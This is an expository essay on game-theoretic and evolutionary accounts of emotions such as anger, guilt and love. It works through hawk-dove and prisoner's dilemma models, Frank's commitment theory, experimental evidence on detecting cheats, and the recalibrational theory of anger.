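# Emotions as Evolved Strategies: The Game-Theoretic Explanation and Its Limits

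## The claim and the game theory behind it

People often lose more by taking revenge than they lost in the first place. Someone who lends a $40 coat to an acquaintance and never gets it back may give up a week of evenings and a friendship or two to make the acquaintance suffer, with no prospect of recovering the coat. Economists usually assume that a rational person considers only future gains and losses. By that standard, the revenge is a mistake, and the rage behind it looks like a malfunction.

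Supporters of the game-theoretic explanation of emotions argue that rage is useful. People think twice before cheating someone prone to it, so the tendency can be beneficial on average even if many individual outbursts do the person more harm than good. Supporters extend the argument to guilt that nobody else would notice, and to shame, jealousy, grief and even depression. They see these emotions as strategies that won out in social competition among human ancestors. A "strategy" here is just a rule that links situations to behaviour. Nobody needs to have planned it, and the person who follows it need not know it exists.

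Discussions of this idea often use the word "rationalist", which can refer to two groups. The first is economists and game theorists who find emotions useful for their effects, however they feel. Robert Frank, for example, argues that passions make threats and promises believable. *Is Anger Optimal?*, a short piece by the Harvard economist Greg Mankiw (2006), suggests that anger and gratitude may lead people to play some of the games of life well without thinking about them. Behavioural economists, by contrast, usually use psychology to explain why people fall short of rationality. The second group is writers around LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning that grew out of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays. Neither use of the word refers to the older philosophical doctrine that reason, rather than experience, is the chief source of knowledge.

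### From favours to emotion programs

The modern form of the idea starts with the biologist Robert Trivers, who published a theory of reciprocal altruism in 1971. Trivers argued that helping unrelated individuals, even to one's own disadvantage, can spread through a population if the help tends to be returned later. The difficulty is that some individuals cheat by taking help and giving none.

In *How the Mind Works*, Pinker (1997) imagines a species of bird that can pick disease-carrying ticks off every part of its body except the top of its head. All the birds benefit if they groom one another's heads. But a bird that accepts grooming and never returns it saves time for feeding, and its descendants take over. A third type of bird grooms strangers and past helpers but refuses any bird that once refused it. Once there are a few of these grudge-bearers, they prosper, because they groom one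 another and stop wasting effort on cheats. This arrangement works only if helping takes little from the helper and greatly benefits the recipient, the roles often reverse, and the animals can recognise individuals and remember how they behaved. Humans are one of the few species that meet these conditions.

Trivers interpreted a set of human emotions as adaptations for this kind of exchange. Liking leads people to start partnerships and keep them going. Anger protects generous people from exploitation by moving them to punish cheats or break off relations. Gratitude makes the urge to repay stronger the more the giver gave up and the more the favour helped. Sympathy directs help to people in need, who will be the most grateful for it, and guilt pushes cheats to make amends before their victims withdraw for good.

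Much of the detail comes from what Trivers called subtle cheating, which means giving back enough to keep a partner interested but less than a fair return. A partner who insists on fairness may lose a deal that was still worth having, so it helps to have feelings that respond to degrees of unfairness as well as to outright theft. Once real guilt or real friendship earns trust, a good imitation earns it too, so people gain from learning to tell the two apart. Pinker supports Trivers's assumptions by citing experimental social psychology and studies of other cultures, then adds that readers will hardly need the evidence because so many examples from their own lives will come to mind. Such examples are weak support for an evolutionary explanation, because recognising how guilt behaves is much easier than knowing where it came from.

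Trivers's list covers feelings about exchange. In *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides argued much more broadly that emotions in general match special modes of operation to situations that recurred over evolutionary time. In their view, the mind contains many programs for particular jobs, such as sleeping, finding food or watching for predators, and some of these interfere with each other. For example, a person can't fall asleep while fleeing a lion. An emotion, on this account, is a higher-level program that turns some of the others up and some of them down.

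*The Evolutionary Psychology of the Emotions* (Tooby and Cosmides, 2008) uses the example of fear in a person alone at night who may have a stalker. The person's hearing sharpens, while hunger and interest in charming a mate fade. A hallway closet or the branches of a tree begin to look like hiding places. The person also needs less evidence than usual before reacting, and so notices more real predators but has more false alarms. Tooby and Cosmides think that selection could build such a programme only for situations that recurred, had a reliable structure, gave recognisable cues, required coordination among the mind's programmes, and made errors very harmful.

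They call an emotion "a bet placed under conditions of uncertainty", which gives a fairly exact meaning to the claim that feelings are beneficial on average. Someone who runs from a rustling bush nine times for nothing and once from a lion is better off than someone who never runs. The average covers many ancestors and many occasions, so one wasted sprint or ruinous act of revenge does not count against the theory. It also covers ancestral conditions, and the odds may have changed since.

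Explaining revenge requires game theory because the value of a vengeful temper depends on how many other people have one and on what people do when they expect retaliation. Fear of lions can be explained without it, since the best response to a lion hardly depends on how brave other people are.

### Fighting over a prize

A game is a model of an interaction in which each party's result, or payoff, depends on what the others do. In evolutionary models, a strategy's payoff is its effect on reproduction or on how often others copy it.

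John Maynard Smith and George Price analysed one of the simplest contests, the hawk-dove game, in 1973, and J. McKenzie Alexander sets it out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002). Two individuals want the same prize, worth V. A hawk attacks and keeps fighting until it suffers an injury or the opponent backs down. A dove retreats from any attack, and two doves share the prize. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of taking the prize and an even chance of an injury that costs C, so each earns (V − C)/2 on average. With a prize of 4 and an injury cost of 10, the payoffs are:

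| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| A hawk earns | −3 | 4 |
| A dove earns | 0 | 2 |

A lone hawk among doves earns 4, while the doves earn 2 from one another. A lone dove among hawks earns 0, which is still better than the loss of 3 that hawks take from fighting each other. To find the stable mix, let p be the share of hawks. A hawk then earns −3p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 7p, and a dove earns 2(1 − p), or 2 − 2p. The two are equal when 5p = 2, so the stable share of hawks is 4/10, or V/C in the general formula.

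The replicator dynamics are usually used to explain how a population reaches this mixture. Under this rule, strategies that earn more than the population's average spread and the others shrink. In each generation, a strategy's new share is its old share multiplied by its fitness and divided by the average fitness. Suppose that every individual has a baseline fitness of 10, to which the game adds or subtracts, and that hawks start at 20 per cent. Hawks then have a fitness of 12.6 against an average of 11.8, so their share rises to about 21.4 per cent and keeps rising towards 40. If hawks start at 70 per cent, they earn −0.9 from the game while doves earn 0.6, so the hawks' share falls. Every population that starts with both types ends up at 40 per cent hawks, and these starting populations make up that outcome's basin of attraction.

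Maynard Smith also gave a test for whether newcomers can invade a population, regardless of the path the population takes. An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that a rare alternative cannot displace once nearly everyone follows it. It must earn more against itself than any alternative earns against it or, if some alternative ties, it must earn more against that alternative than the alternative earns against itself. Take the strategy of playing hawk four times in ten. Every strategy earns 1.2 against it, so all alternatives tie. But against a newcomer who plays hawk with some other probability q, it earns 5(0.4 − q)² more than the newcomer earns against its own kind. This difference is always positive, so the mixture is evolutionarily stable.

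Members of the stable population average 1.2, whereas a population of doves would average 2. A feeling can therefore be part of a stable strategy and still leave everyone worse off. The figure of 40 per cent could describe a population in which four in ten people always lose their temper, or one in which everybody does so four times in ten. The model covers only behaviour, so it does not support the further hypothesis that anger produces hawkish behaviour in people.

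### Cheating, retaliation and the chance of another round

The grooming birds face a different game, the prisoner's dilemma. It goes back to an experiment of early 1950 in which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in succession. Each player either cooperates or cheats. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 it looks like this:

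| | Partner cooperates | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperator earns | 2 | 0 |
| A cheat earns | 3 | 1 |

A player earns one point more by cheating, whatever the partner does, but two cheats get only 1 point each, compared with 2 each for two cooperators. If pairs meet at random and play once, the replicator dynamics drive cooperation towards zero in any population that starts with some cheats.

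Repetition changes the sum. Suppose that after each round there is a probability w that the same two play again, and that one of them follows a rule of permanent retaliation: cooperate until the partner cheats, then cheat for ever. A partner who always cooperates with this player can expect

2 + 2w + 2w² + … = 2/(1 − w).

A partner who cheats at once gets 3 in the first round and 1 in every round after it:

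3 + w + w² + … = 3 + w/(1 − w).

Cooperation does at least as well when 2/(1 − w) ≥ 3 + w/(1 − w). Multiplying through by (1 − w) gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2w, so w must be at least one half. At exactly one half, cooperating and cheating are both worth 4. At nine tenths, cooperating is worth 20 and cheating 12. Cheating later does not help, because the comparison is the same in every round. This result depends on the players not knowing which round is the last. If they knew, they would cheat in that round. They would then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before it, so they would cheat there too, and so on back to the first round.

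This explains how cooperation can last once it is common. Whether it gets started depends on which basin of attraction the population begins in. Suppose a population contains only permanent retaliators and players who always cheat, and w is nine tenths. Retaliators earn 20 with each other and 9 against a cheat, while cheats earn 12 against a retaliator and 10 with each other. The two types do equally well when retaliators make up one ninth of the population. Above that share retaliation spreads, and below it cheating does. In general the threshold is (1 − w)/w, so if w is six tenths, retaliators must make up more than two thirds of the population to spread. This is why Pinker's grudge-bearing birds need a "toehold", and its size depends heavily on how long relationships last.

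The assumption about who meets whom matters as much. The philosopher Brian Skyrms studied a game in which two players each demand some slices of a ten-slice cake and get nothing if the demands add up to more than ten. Alexander's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports that equal division evolved from about 62 per cent of starting populations, while others settled into a mixture of greedy and modest demands. When players were somewhat more likely to meet others making the same demand, equal division became almost certain. A modeller who wants fairness or grudges to evolve can adjust several such assumptions.

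Permanent retaliation is also not evolutionarily stable by Maynard Smith's definition. In a population of retaliators, nobody cheats, so a player who always cooperates earns exactly as much as they do. Such players can therefore become more common by chance, and if enough of them accumulate, cheats can again succeed by exploiting them.

Mankiw, following a suggestion of Pinker's, connects feelings with tit-for-tat, a milder rule that cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. It did well in a computer tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Anger moves people to answer cheating with cheating, and gratitude moves them to answer cooperation with cooperation, so a person with both feelings plays something like tit-for-tat without needing to know the rule. Anger may also make the threat of punishment more credible, because an angry victim is harder to persuade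 to forgive. After a betrayal, both players would gain by making up, since renewed cooperation brings each of them 2 a round instead of 1. A calm victim will see this and be tempted to forgive, and a cheat who expects forgiveness has little to fear.

The repeated game explains only part of the coat example. In the model, the victim retaliates by no longer cooperating, and loses nothing by doing so once the partner has turned to cheating for good. The lender of the coat accepts a loss in order to harm someone, perhaps someone they will never deal with again. Explaining this requires a theory of threats that hurt the person who carries them out.

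### Adaptations, by-products and motives

A model showing that vengeful anger would have benefited our ancestors does not establish that people have it for that reason. An adaptation is a trait that exists because it helped ancestors reproduce by solving a recurring problem. A by-product exists because it accompanies an adaptation, as the redness of blood accompanies a molecule that carries oxygen. The capacity for anger might be an adaptation, while people's habit of pursuing revenge when it no longer benefits them might be a by-product of, say, a good memory for injuries. A stable strategy could also be a custom, because the replicator dynamics describe people imitating whoever does better as well as genes spreading.

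Tooby and Cosmides argue that when behaviour suits its circumstances, the match is either a coincidence or the result of an adaptation, and that natural selection is the only known natural process that builds complex functional design. This argument applies to an emotion only once someone has shown that it has such a design. In his essay *Evolutionary Psychology*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky concludes too quickly that anger exists because angry ancestors had more children and that it could have arisen no other way. There is dispute over what would show such design, and the research on jealousy has drawn the sharpest criticism.

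Yudkowsky's claim about motives is much stronger. The theory that anger evolved because it aided reproduction does not imply that people are thinking about children, even subconsciously, when someone punches them in the nose. People often object that they have no such thought, and they are right, but this is consistent with the theory. Yudkowsky's companion essay on the same site, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, uses taste as an example. Sugar and fat were scarce fifty thousand years ago, and people who liked them left more descendants. Those descendants still like them, even though ice cream is now cheap and the liking harms them. Someone whose aim was to spread their genes would stop eating it. People instead act on the adaptation they inherited, whether or not it still aids reproduction.

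Yudkowsky credits the idea to Tooby and Cosmides, who warned in 1990 against mistaking the "goal" of evolution for a goal of the organism. Applied to anger, the idea separates four things: this evening's burst of fury, the brain circuitry that produces such bursts, the genes that help build the circuitry, and the ancestral history that explains the genes. The fury is a psychological state whose motive is to punish the acquaintance, while the ancestral history is an evolutionary cause and not something in the angry person's mind.

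Pinker uses the same separation to answer a common complaint, that the theory turns kindness into a business tactic. He argues that people feel real sympathy because it helped their ancestors, not because they hope to gain by it, and that those ancestors may have been sincerely kind in every generation. Once people became good at spotting fakes, sincerity would have worked best. Whether this reply fully refutes the cynical reading is still an open question, and parental grief is the hardest case for it.

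### Three separate questions

With these distinctions in hand, the claim about the coat comes apart into three questions that people often answer in one breath.

A model can only partly answer whether vengeful anger evolved because it deterred cheats, since that is a question about what happened to our ancestors. Alexander points out that an evolutionary model may rule out some histories but will seldom single one out, and that a modeller can get nearly any result by adjusting the dynamics and the starting conditions. A successful model shows how a feeling could have spread, but showing that it did spread that way takes other kinds of evidence, such as evidence that the feeling responds to the cues that matter according to the theory and ignores others that would matter just as much on a rival account.

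That history may explain why this lender is furious tonight, if the theft set off a capacity that everyone shares. But the lender's family may have taught its children never to let an insult pass, or the lender may have slept badly, or may be angry about something else and directing that anger at the loss of the coat. The history describes an average over thousands of generations, which is compatible with any of these causes.

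Whether the lender's fury is justified depends on facts the model leaves out, starting with whether the acquaintance did wrong. Philosophers call an emotion fitting when it represents its object correctly, and anger represents its object as a wrongdoer. If the acquaintance returned the coat the next morning and a housemate put it in the wrong closet, the anger does not fit, however much the same disposition helped the lender's ancestors.

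## Love, revenge and honesty as commitments

The lender of the coat would benefit from a reputation for taking revenge, but taking revenge leaves the lender worse off. This is a commitment problem, in which a person would gain from making a threat or promise but would not benefit from carrying it out when the time comes.

The economist Thomas Schelling explored such problems in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one case, a kidnapper has second thoughts and wants to free his victim, but fears that she will go to the police. She promises to keep quiet, but both know that once she is free she will have no reason to keep her word. According to Prospect's *Virtue is a grace*, Schelling suggests that she confess a terrible crime of her own, so that each can ruin the other, though few victims have done anything as bad as kidnapping.

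Other commitments also work by giving up an option. A general who burns the bridges behind the army cannot retreat, and an enemy who sees this may retreat instead. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, apply the idea to a house seller who answers a low offer by shouting and storming out. A buyer who thinks the seller cannot be reasoned with may pay more than they would pay a calm one.

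Most people can't commit themselves to a threat or promise by removing their other options, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it. Two economists, Jack Hirshleifer in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987) and Robert Frank in his book *Passions Within Reason* (1988), proposed that feelings can commit people instead. An angry person will retaliate, and a loving or guilt-prone person will keep faith, even when calculation at that moment would favour doing otherwise. Other people who know this will take it into account when deciding how to act.

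*The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) illustrates the value of commitment with an ultimatum game over 4 euros. A proposer suggests a split in whole euros, and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money will take 1 euro rather than nothing, so the proposer has no need to offer more. But if the responder would rather get nothing than accept less than 2 euros, and the proposer knows this, the proposer does best by offering 2. The responder therefore gains from being known to reject low offers, even though actually rejecting one would lose money.

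### The price of a temper

Suppose a thief wants to steal a briefcase worth $200, and getting it back would cost its owner $300 in lost earnings and fees. An owner who looks only at future gains and losses will let it go, and a thief who knows this can take it safely. If the briefcase is stolen, an owner too furious to let it go ends up $300 worse off, compared with $200 for the calm owner.

The furious owner can still lose less than the calm owner if the temper deters enough thieves. Each time a thief considers the briefcase, the calm owner loses $200. If the temper deters a share d of these thieves, the furious owner loses $300(1 − d) on average, which is less than $200 when d is greater than one third. If nobody knows about the temper, d is zero and the furious owner loses $100 more per theft than the calm owner.

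Observers are likely to underrate such a temper because they see the outbursts that follow a theft but not the thefts it prevents. A 1989 review of Frank's book in The New York Review of Books compares this effect to nuclear deterrence. Retaliating after a first strike would do the victim no good, so the threat deters only an attacker who expects the victim to retaliate anyway.

A temper also puts off people who never meant to steal anything. Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that proposers in the ultimatum game would rather deal with responders who reject less. Visible honesty has the opposite effect, because people looking for someone to trust will seek out a partner who can't bring themselves to cheat. The lender of the coat may lose a friendship or two this way, in addition to the week of evenings. A commitment to revenge also need not help anyone else. A responder who can hold out for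 half the money gets a larger share of a fixed sum, and when the threat fails, both players get nothing.

### A partner who keeps looking

Love raises the same problem with promises. Imagine a couple who each get 5 units of benefit a year from living together. If they move to another city, each loses 20 units once and then gets 10 a year instead of 5, so they need four years to make up the loss. Suppose one of them would leave for anyone slightly better and has a one-in-three chance each year of meeting such a person, so the relationship will last three years on average. The other partner can expect to gain only 15 extra units from the move, less than the 20 lost, and sensibly refuses to go.

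If the first partner ignored slight improvements, and the yearly chance of a break-up fell to one in ten, the relationship would last ten years on average and the move would bring an extra 50. Even the partner inclined to look elsewhere might prefer this life. But a promise to stay means little from someone who stays only because nobody better has turned up. Frank argues that love solves this problem by binding a person to one particular partner, regardless of how that partner compares with others. Marriage law also helps keep couples together by making it expensive to leave.

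The later article *The Affections and the Passions* (Hirshleifer, 1993) distinguishes affections, which are lasting goodwill or ill will towards a particular person, from passions, which are reactions to what someone has just done. Love for a partner is an affection and vengeful fury is a passion. Either can induce a selfish person to cooperate, but only within limits. Hirshleifer's example of failure is King Lear, whose generosity to his daughters does not make them treat him well. Hirshleifer also insisted that emotional people must gain materially, not just feel good, for their type to survive in competition with cool calculators. Someone whose love led them to keep giving to a partner who gave nothing back would not meet this condition.

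### Why the feeling has to show

These feelings work as commitments only if other people can see them. Frank (1987) writes in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* that a blush may give away a lie and embarrass the liar, but that being a known blusher can be a great advantage in situations that require trust. Two friends who want to open a restaurant, one to cook and the other to keep the accounts, could each rob the other without much risk. They can go ahead if each can see that the other would feel terrible about doing so.

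The sign must also be hard to fake. If anyone could blush at will, cheats would do so whenever it suited them, and people would start to ignore blushes. Fake apologies raise the same problem. In his blog review *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, Collins (2012) doubts that faking is hard enough, since many psychopaths manage to appear trustworthy. He suspects that cheats may fail mainly because people eventually find them out, in which case reputation matters more than any emotional signal.

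It is also puzzling how such a signal could begin, because nobody would look for a sign of guilt before one existed. In Frank's account, guilt and similar feelings first helped people control their own impulses, by making a cheater feel bad now about a loss that would otherwise be felt only later. These feelings happened to have visible signs, and once other people learned to read the signs, selection refined them for communication. Frank offers this only as a possible history, but it gives the feeling a use before anyone could see it.

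### Honest people and cheats in one population

Frank also used a model to explain why a population might contain both honest people and cheats. Suppose two honest partners earn 4 each from a joint venture, and an honest person with a cheating partner earns 0. An honest person can spend 1 to inspect potential partners closely enough to avoid the cheats.

Let h be the share of honest people. An honest person who checks always finds an honest partner and earns 4 − 1 = 3. One who doesn't check earns 4 with probability h and 0 otherwise, or 4h on average. Honest people are indifferent about checking when 4h = 3, that is, when 75 per cent of the population is honest.

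To see why the mixture lasts, suppose that a cheat earns 6 from an honest partner and 2 from another cheat. If 90 per cent of people are honest, checking is not worth the trouble and everyone pairs up at random. Honest people then earn 3.6 on average, while cheats earn 5.6 because nobody is checking for them, so cheating spreads. If only 60 per cent are honest, all the honest people check. They earn 3, while the cheats can deal only with each other and earn 2, so honesty spreads. The share of honest people therefore moves back towards 75 per cent from either side.

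The figure of 75 per cent depends on the cost of checking. If checking costs c, the share of honest people settles at 1 − c/4, so at a cost of 0.4, nine in ten people are honest. At a cost of 2 or more, honest people who check earn no more than cheats, so honesty cannot recover once it has declined.

The calculation also assumes that a cheat cannot look honest. Biologists call this a green-beard explanation, after an imaginary gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them kind to other people with green beards. Such a gene is vulnerable to a mutant that has the beard but not the kindness. Koliofotis (2021), in *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality*, accepts that Frank's formal model has this weakness. The model includes honest people who carry the sign of honesty and cheats who lack it, but it leaves out cheats who carry the sign, and these cheats take over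 once a modeller adds them.

Koliofotis thinks Frank's book contains a better argument. If sympathy causes both the kind behaviour and the facial expression, a mutation that removes the sympathy also removes the expression. The argument is valid, but whether emotions are built like this is an empirical question. If the expression were even partly independent of the sympathy, selection could favour slightly better fakes generation after generation. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* describes the likely result as an arms race between reading other people's intentions and manipulating how they read one's own, which may or may not end in a standoff.

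### Can people spot a cheat?

Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested this in 1993. They had 99 strangers talk in groups of three for 30 minutes. The participants knew they would then play one round of the prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two, for payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 dollars, and they could make any promises they liked. Anyone who planned to cheat therefore had good reason to seem trustworthy. Each participant then predicted what the other two would do. The 198 predictions were right more often than chance would explain.

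*We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) reports three similar studies and combines them with the original and two earlier replications, covering about 700 people and nearly 1,400 predictions. It measures accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a judge predicts cooperation from someone who cooperates, divided by the odds that the judge predicts it from someone who cheats. A value of 1 means the judge can't tell them apart. The pooled value was 2.19 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57). One of the new studies found no effect (0.90), and another found a strong one (4.00).

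So people have some ability to predict cheating, but it is weak. Suppose a judge trusts 80 per cent of the people who will cheat. With an odds ratio of 2.19, the same judge will trust about 90 per cent of those who will cooperate. In a population that is 75 per cent honest, someone who deals only with people this judge trusts has a 77 per cent chance of getting an honest partner. In Frank's example, that improvement raises the expected payoff by less than a tenth of a point, while checking reduces it by a full point. Even a judge who rejected nearly everybody would gain less than half a point. Judgements this accurate, made after half an hour of conversation, could not keep the population at 75 per cent honest. Checking would have to reduce the payoff by much less, or people would need to know each other much better.

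The participants may have been detecting a lie, since someone who has just promised not to cheat but plans to do so within minutes may look shifty. Frank's theory is about a lasting disposition, which should be visible before anyone has a plan to hide. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) came closer to testing this in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*. They had 105 students chat in groups of three for ten minutes, and only then told them about the game. Each student could keep $3 or hand it to a partner, who would receive double. Of the students' 206 guesses about how their partners had treated them, 109 were right, compared with the 108 expected by chance.

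In 87 per cent of cases, the students' guesses matched their own decision about the same partner. They may have assumed that their partners would treat them as they had treated their partners, or have used the guess to justify a choice they had already made. Manson and colleagues also counted four gestures that an earlier study had linked to untrustworthiness, such as crossing the arms and touching the face, but these did not predict who would cheat. People who watched the conversations on video without knowing about the game did slightly better than chance, but the difference could easily be luck.

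The evidence on smiles is mixed. Reed and DeScioli's review reports that Reed and others filmed players making promises before a prisoner's dilemma and found that those who smiled more were more likely to cooperate. This was true of felt smiles, which involve a muscle around the eye, and also of more contrived smiles, which don't. If smiles are informative because pretenders can't produce them, the contrived ones should not have predicted cooperation. People who received smiles did not reliably cooperate more in return, although they have in some other experiments.

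### Angry faces

*The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* (Reed, DeScioli and Pinker, 2014) reports the best-known experiment on threats. Its 870 participants (Medical Xpress, 2014) took part online in an ultimatum game over one dollar. Before making an offer, a proposer read a written demand from the responder and watched a short clip of the responder's face. The supposed responder was an actress who looked either angry or neutral. She demanded either half the money, which people often insist on in such games, or 70 per cent, which is a less credible demand.

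Proposers who faced the demand for 70 per cent offered more, on average, when the face was angry. When the demand was for half, the expression made no difference. This pattern fits the commitment theory better than the simpler idea that people give way to anyone who looks angry, because anger mattered only where the threat was doubtful. The experiment gives less support to the claim that angry faces are hard to fake, because a trained actress made the angry face on cue and it still raised offers.

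The experiment also leaves open whether angry people carry out their threats. *Predictably Angry* (van Leeuwen, Noussair and colleagues, 2014) looked for that connection. The researchers photographed people before telling them that they would play an ultimatum game. According to the published version, they later showed other people pairs of these photographs, each with one person who had rejected a low offer and one who had accepted. The observers picked out the rejecter more often than chance would predict, especially when the rejecter had been angry. The people in the photographs were not acting, and the sign was present before the provocation, as the theory requires.

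Words may create commitment too. In *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) model anger as depending on what a person believed would happen. On this view, a threat can change what both sides expect, and if the threatener's expectations are then disappointed, they may become angry enough to carry it out. In their experiment, one side could send messages in some games but not in others, and the links between messages, beliefs and punishment fitted the model. If this is right, making a threat can make a person more likely to carry it out, even when the two sides cannot see each other's faces.

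It is well established that people turn down low offers in ultimatum games, even though this loses them money. They do so less often when a computer has generated the offer. Akdeniz and van Veelen cite this difference against the view that people merely dislike unequal results, since an unfair split is just as unequal when it comes from a computer. Anger at a person who chose to be unfair explains the difference more naturally, though anger may also serve as a demand for better treatment, whether or not there is a threat to carry out.

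### Does the game theory make sense?

In *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, Ross and Dumouchel (2004) raise a more basic objection to the theory. They argue that Frank must rely on constrained maximization, the philosopher David Gauthier's proposal that it can be rational to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with others who are disposed to do the same. They agree with the game theorist Ken Binmore, an earlier critic of the idea, that there is no consistent mathematics for games that allow it.

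Guilt illustrates the difficulty most clearly. Suppose a prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the 1993 experiment, in which a cheat earns 3 from a cooperator, but cheating a cooperator also causes guilt that takes away 2 points. Cheating a cooperator is now worth only 1, less than the 2 points from cooperating. Against a partner who cheats, cheating still earns 1 and cooperating 0. The best choice now depends on the partner, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Game theorists call it an assurance game, because two guilt-prone people will be happy to cooperate as long as each is sure the other will. If the payoffs already include the guilt and cheating still earns more, then a player who cooperates is choosing what they like less, and the payoffs no longer describe what the player wants.

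Ross and Dumouchel accept that emotions can act as commitments in assurance games, but they want to replace Frank's picture of emotions as inner states that show involuntarily on the face. They see emotions as social signals whose meaning comes from conventions that evolved in a culture. They think these signals are especially useful in bargaining, for showing how strongly people prefer things. On this account, the shouting house seller is informing the buyer about the game they are in, by showing that the seller really would rather keep the house than accept that price.

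Their criticism is right about games between rational players, but it weakens the evolutionary version less. Evolutionary payoffs concern reproduction, so two guilt-prone people can be in an assurance game when payoffs are measured by their feelings and in a prisoner's dilemma when payoffs are measured by their offspring, as we should expect if evolutionary causes are distinct from psychological motives. The ultimatum game also avoids the problem, because one player moves first and responds to the other's known preferences. Ross and Dumouchel's alternative has the same weakness as Frank's theory, because a convention for expressing strong preferences does not stop people from exaggerating them. A seller, for example, gains by seeming to care more about the price than they do.

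The same distinction partly answers a reviewer in The New York Review of Books, who complained that Frank shifts between denying that people care mainly about material benefit and arguing that they gain materially by not caring. Both claims can be true, because the first is about people's motives and the second is about why those motives spread. The reviewer is right that Frank also uses "rational" in two senses. It may be rational to want a vengeful temper even if taking revenge on a given occasion is not, and Frank does not always say which he means.

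### What commitment leaves out

The sociologist Lynn Smith-Lovin thought the whole approach was too narrow. In *Can Emotionality and Rationality be Reconciled?* (1993), she wrote that economists bring in emotions to solve commitment problems, whereas sociologists regard them as a basic feature of social life. She wanted researchers to study how interactions produce emotions, and how emotions direct people's attention towards some comparisons and choices and away from others.

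Frank could reply that a theory of commitment does not have to explain everything people feel. In his book, hunger has a different function: it mobilises a weakened person to look for food. He also allows that an honest person may have acquired a moral sentiment "through intensive cultural conditioning" that built on an inherited capacity. These replies address the charge that he ignores society, but they don't explain why someone feels guilty towards one partner and not another. In the small-talk experiment, students with more psychopathic traits were less likely to cooperate with people who had interrupted them often. A model that sorts people into honest types and cheats does not account for this link between interruptions and cooperation.

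Reputation is a more serious rival explanation, because it can account for honest behaviour without any visible feeling. Sparks and colleagues suspect that students who have just chatted face to face may sense that they could meet again, whatever the experimenter promises, and so play as if their reputation were at stake. Akdeniz and van Veelen answer that people in experiments distinguish quite well between games that are likely to continue and games that are not. They add that the opportunities to gain most from betrayal may be too rare for ordinary reciprocity to prevent it. This is a good reason to take commitment seriously. But they set aside the question of how a commitment stays believable when pretenders would benefit from imitating it, which is the part of Frank's theory with the weakest support.

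The theory has better support for threats than for promises. There is evidence that observers can identify some of the people who will reject a bad offer, and that proposers concede more to a doubtful threat when it comes with an angry face. Strangers seem to have only a slight ability to predict each other's honesty, and some studies find none. Long acquaintance ought to help. In one of the replications, people who already knew each other predicted each other perfectly, but there were very few of them, and another study found no such advantage. Even a clear result would be hard to interpret, because old friends have had years to observe each other's behavior as well as learn each other's feelings.

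## Anger as bargaining for better treatment

A commitment to revenge can explain why an angry person carries out a threat, but not what makes people angry. Suppose someone ruins a friend's silk scarf by using it as a tourniquet to save a bleeding child. The friend will hardly be angry. If the person instead ruined it by wiping ketchup off their face because the napkins were too far away, the friend probably will be, even though the damage is the same. The example comes from the Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *The design and evolved function of anger*, which sets out a theory Aaron Sell developed with Tooby and Cosmides at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

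The recalibrational theory holds that anger evolved for bargaining. Anger starts when someone's behaviour shows that they give the angry person's welfare too little weight, and it pushes them to give that welfare more weight in future. An angry person can apply pressure by threatening harm or by withdrawing help. Friends and partners usually have a lot of help to withdraw, so on this theory anger has as much to do with cooperation as with fighting.

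Some familiar facts about anger fit this idea. Sell, Sznycer and colleagues (2017) point out in *The grammar of anger* that angry people argue far more often than they attack, and often ask offenders why they did it. A sincere apology usually ends the anger even without compensation, which would be surprising if anger existed only to recover losses.

### Putting a number on consideration

In this theory, a welfare trade-off ratio is the weight a person gives to another's welfare relative to their own. Suppose Ben can give Anna a benefit of 10 by giving up 4 of his own. If his ratio toward her is w, he values her benefit at 10w, so he helps when 10w is more than 4, or when w is above 0.4.

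The same ratio limits the harm Ben will do. He will take a benefit B for himself at a cost C to Anna only if B is greater than w × C. Zhang (2023), in *A neurocomputational variable on welfare tradeoffs explains the function and form of online aggression*, gives the example of an act that brings one person 2 and takes 3 from another. Someone with a ratio of 1.5 refrains because the other's loss counts as 4.5, while someone with a ratio of 0.5 counts it as only 1.5 and goes ahead. B and C are amounts of reproductive success, for which money and lost time are only proxies.

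People have different ratios toward different people, usually higher for relatives, friends and anyone powerful than for strangers. A ratio may also change with the stakes. Someone might treat a friend as an equal when they both want a parking space but not when they both want a promotion.

A ratio can be negative, meaning that one person would give something up to make another worse off. Zhang, following later work by Sell, links negative ratios to hatred. Bargaining is pointless with someone who gains from one's losses, and hatred instead moves people to get rid of an enemy or ruin their reputation. A lender who spends weeks making the acquaintance suffer, and would not accept an apology, seems to feel something closer to hatred than to anger as a form of bargaining.

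### What a harm reveals

Anna cannot see Ben's ratio, so she has to infer it from what he does. If he harms her by 10 to gain 2, then 2 must be more than 10w, so his ratio must be below 0.2. If he harms her by 10 to gain 8, she can infer only that his ratio is below 0.8. Suppose Anna feels entitled to a ratio of 0.5. She has reason to be angry in the first case, because Ben's ratio must be lower than that, but not in the second, because someone with a ratio of 0.5 or even 0.7 would have done the same. If the harm rises to 20 while the gain stays at 8, his ratio must be below 0.4, and she again has reason to be angry.

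So anger should increase with the harm and decrease with the offender's gain. It should also depend on what the offender knew. If Ben did not know that Anna would be the one to suffer, his act reveals little about the weight he gives her in particular.

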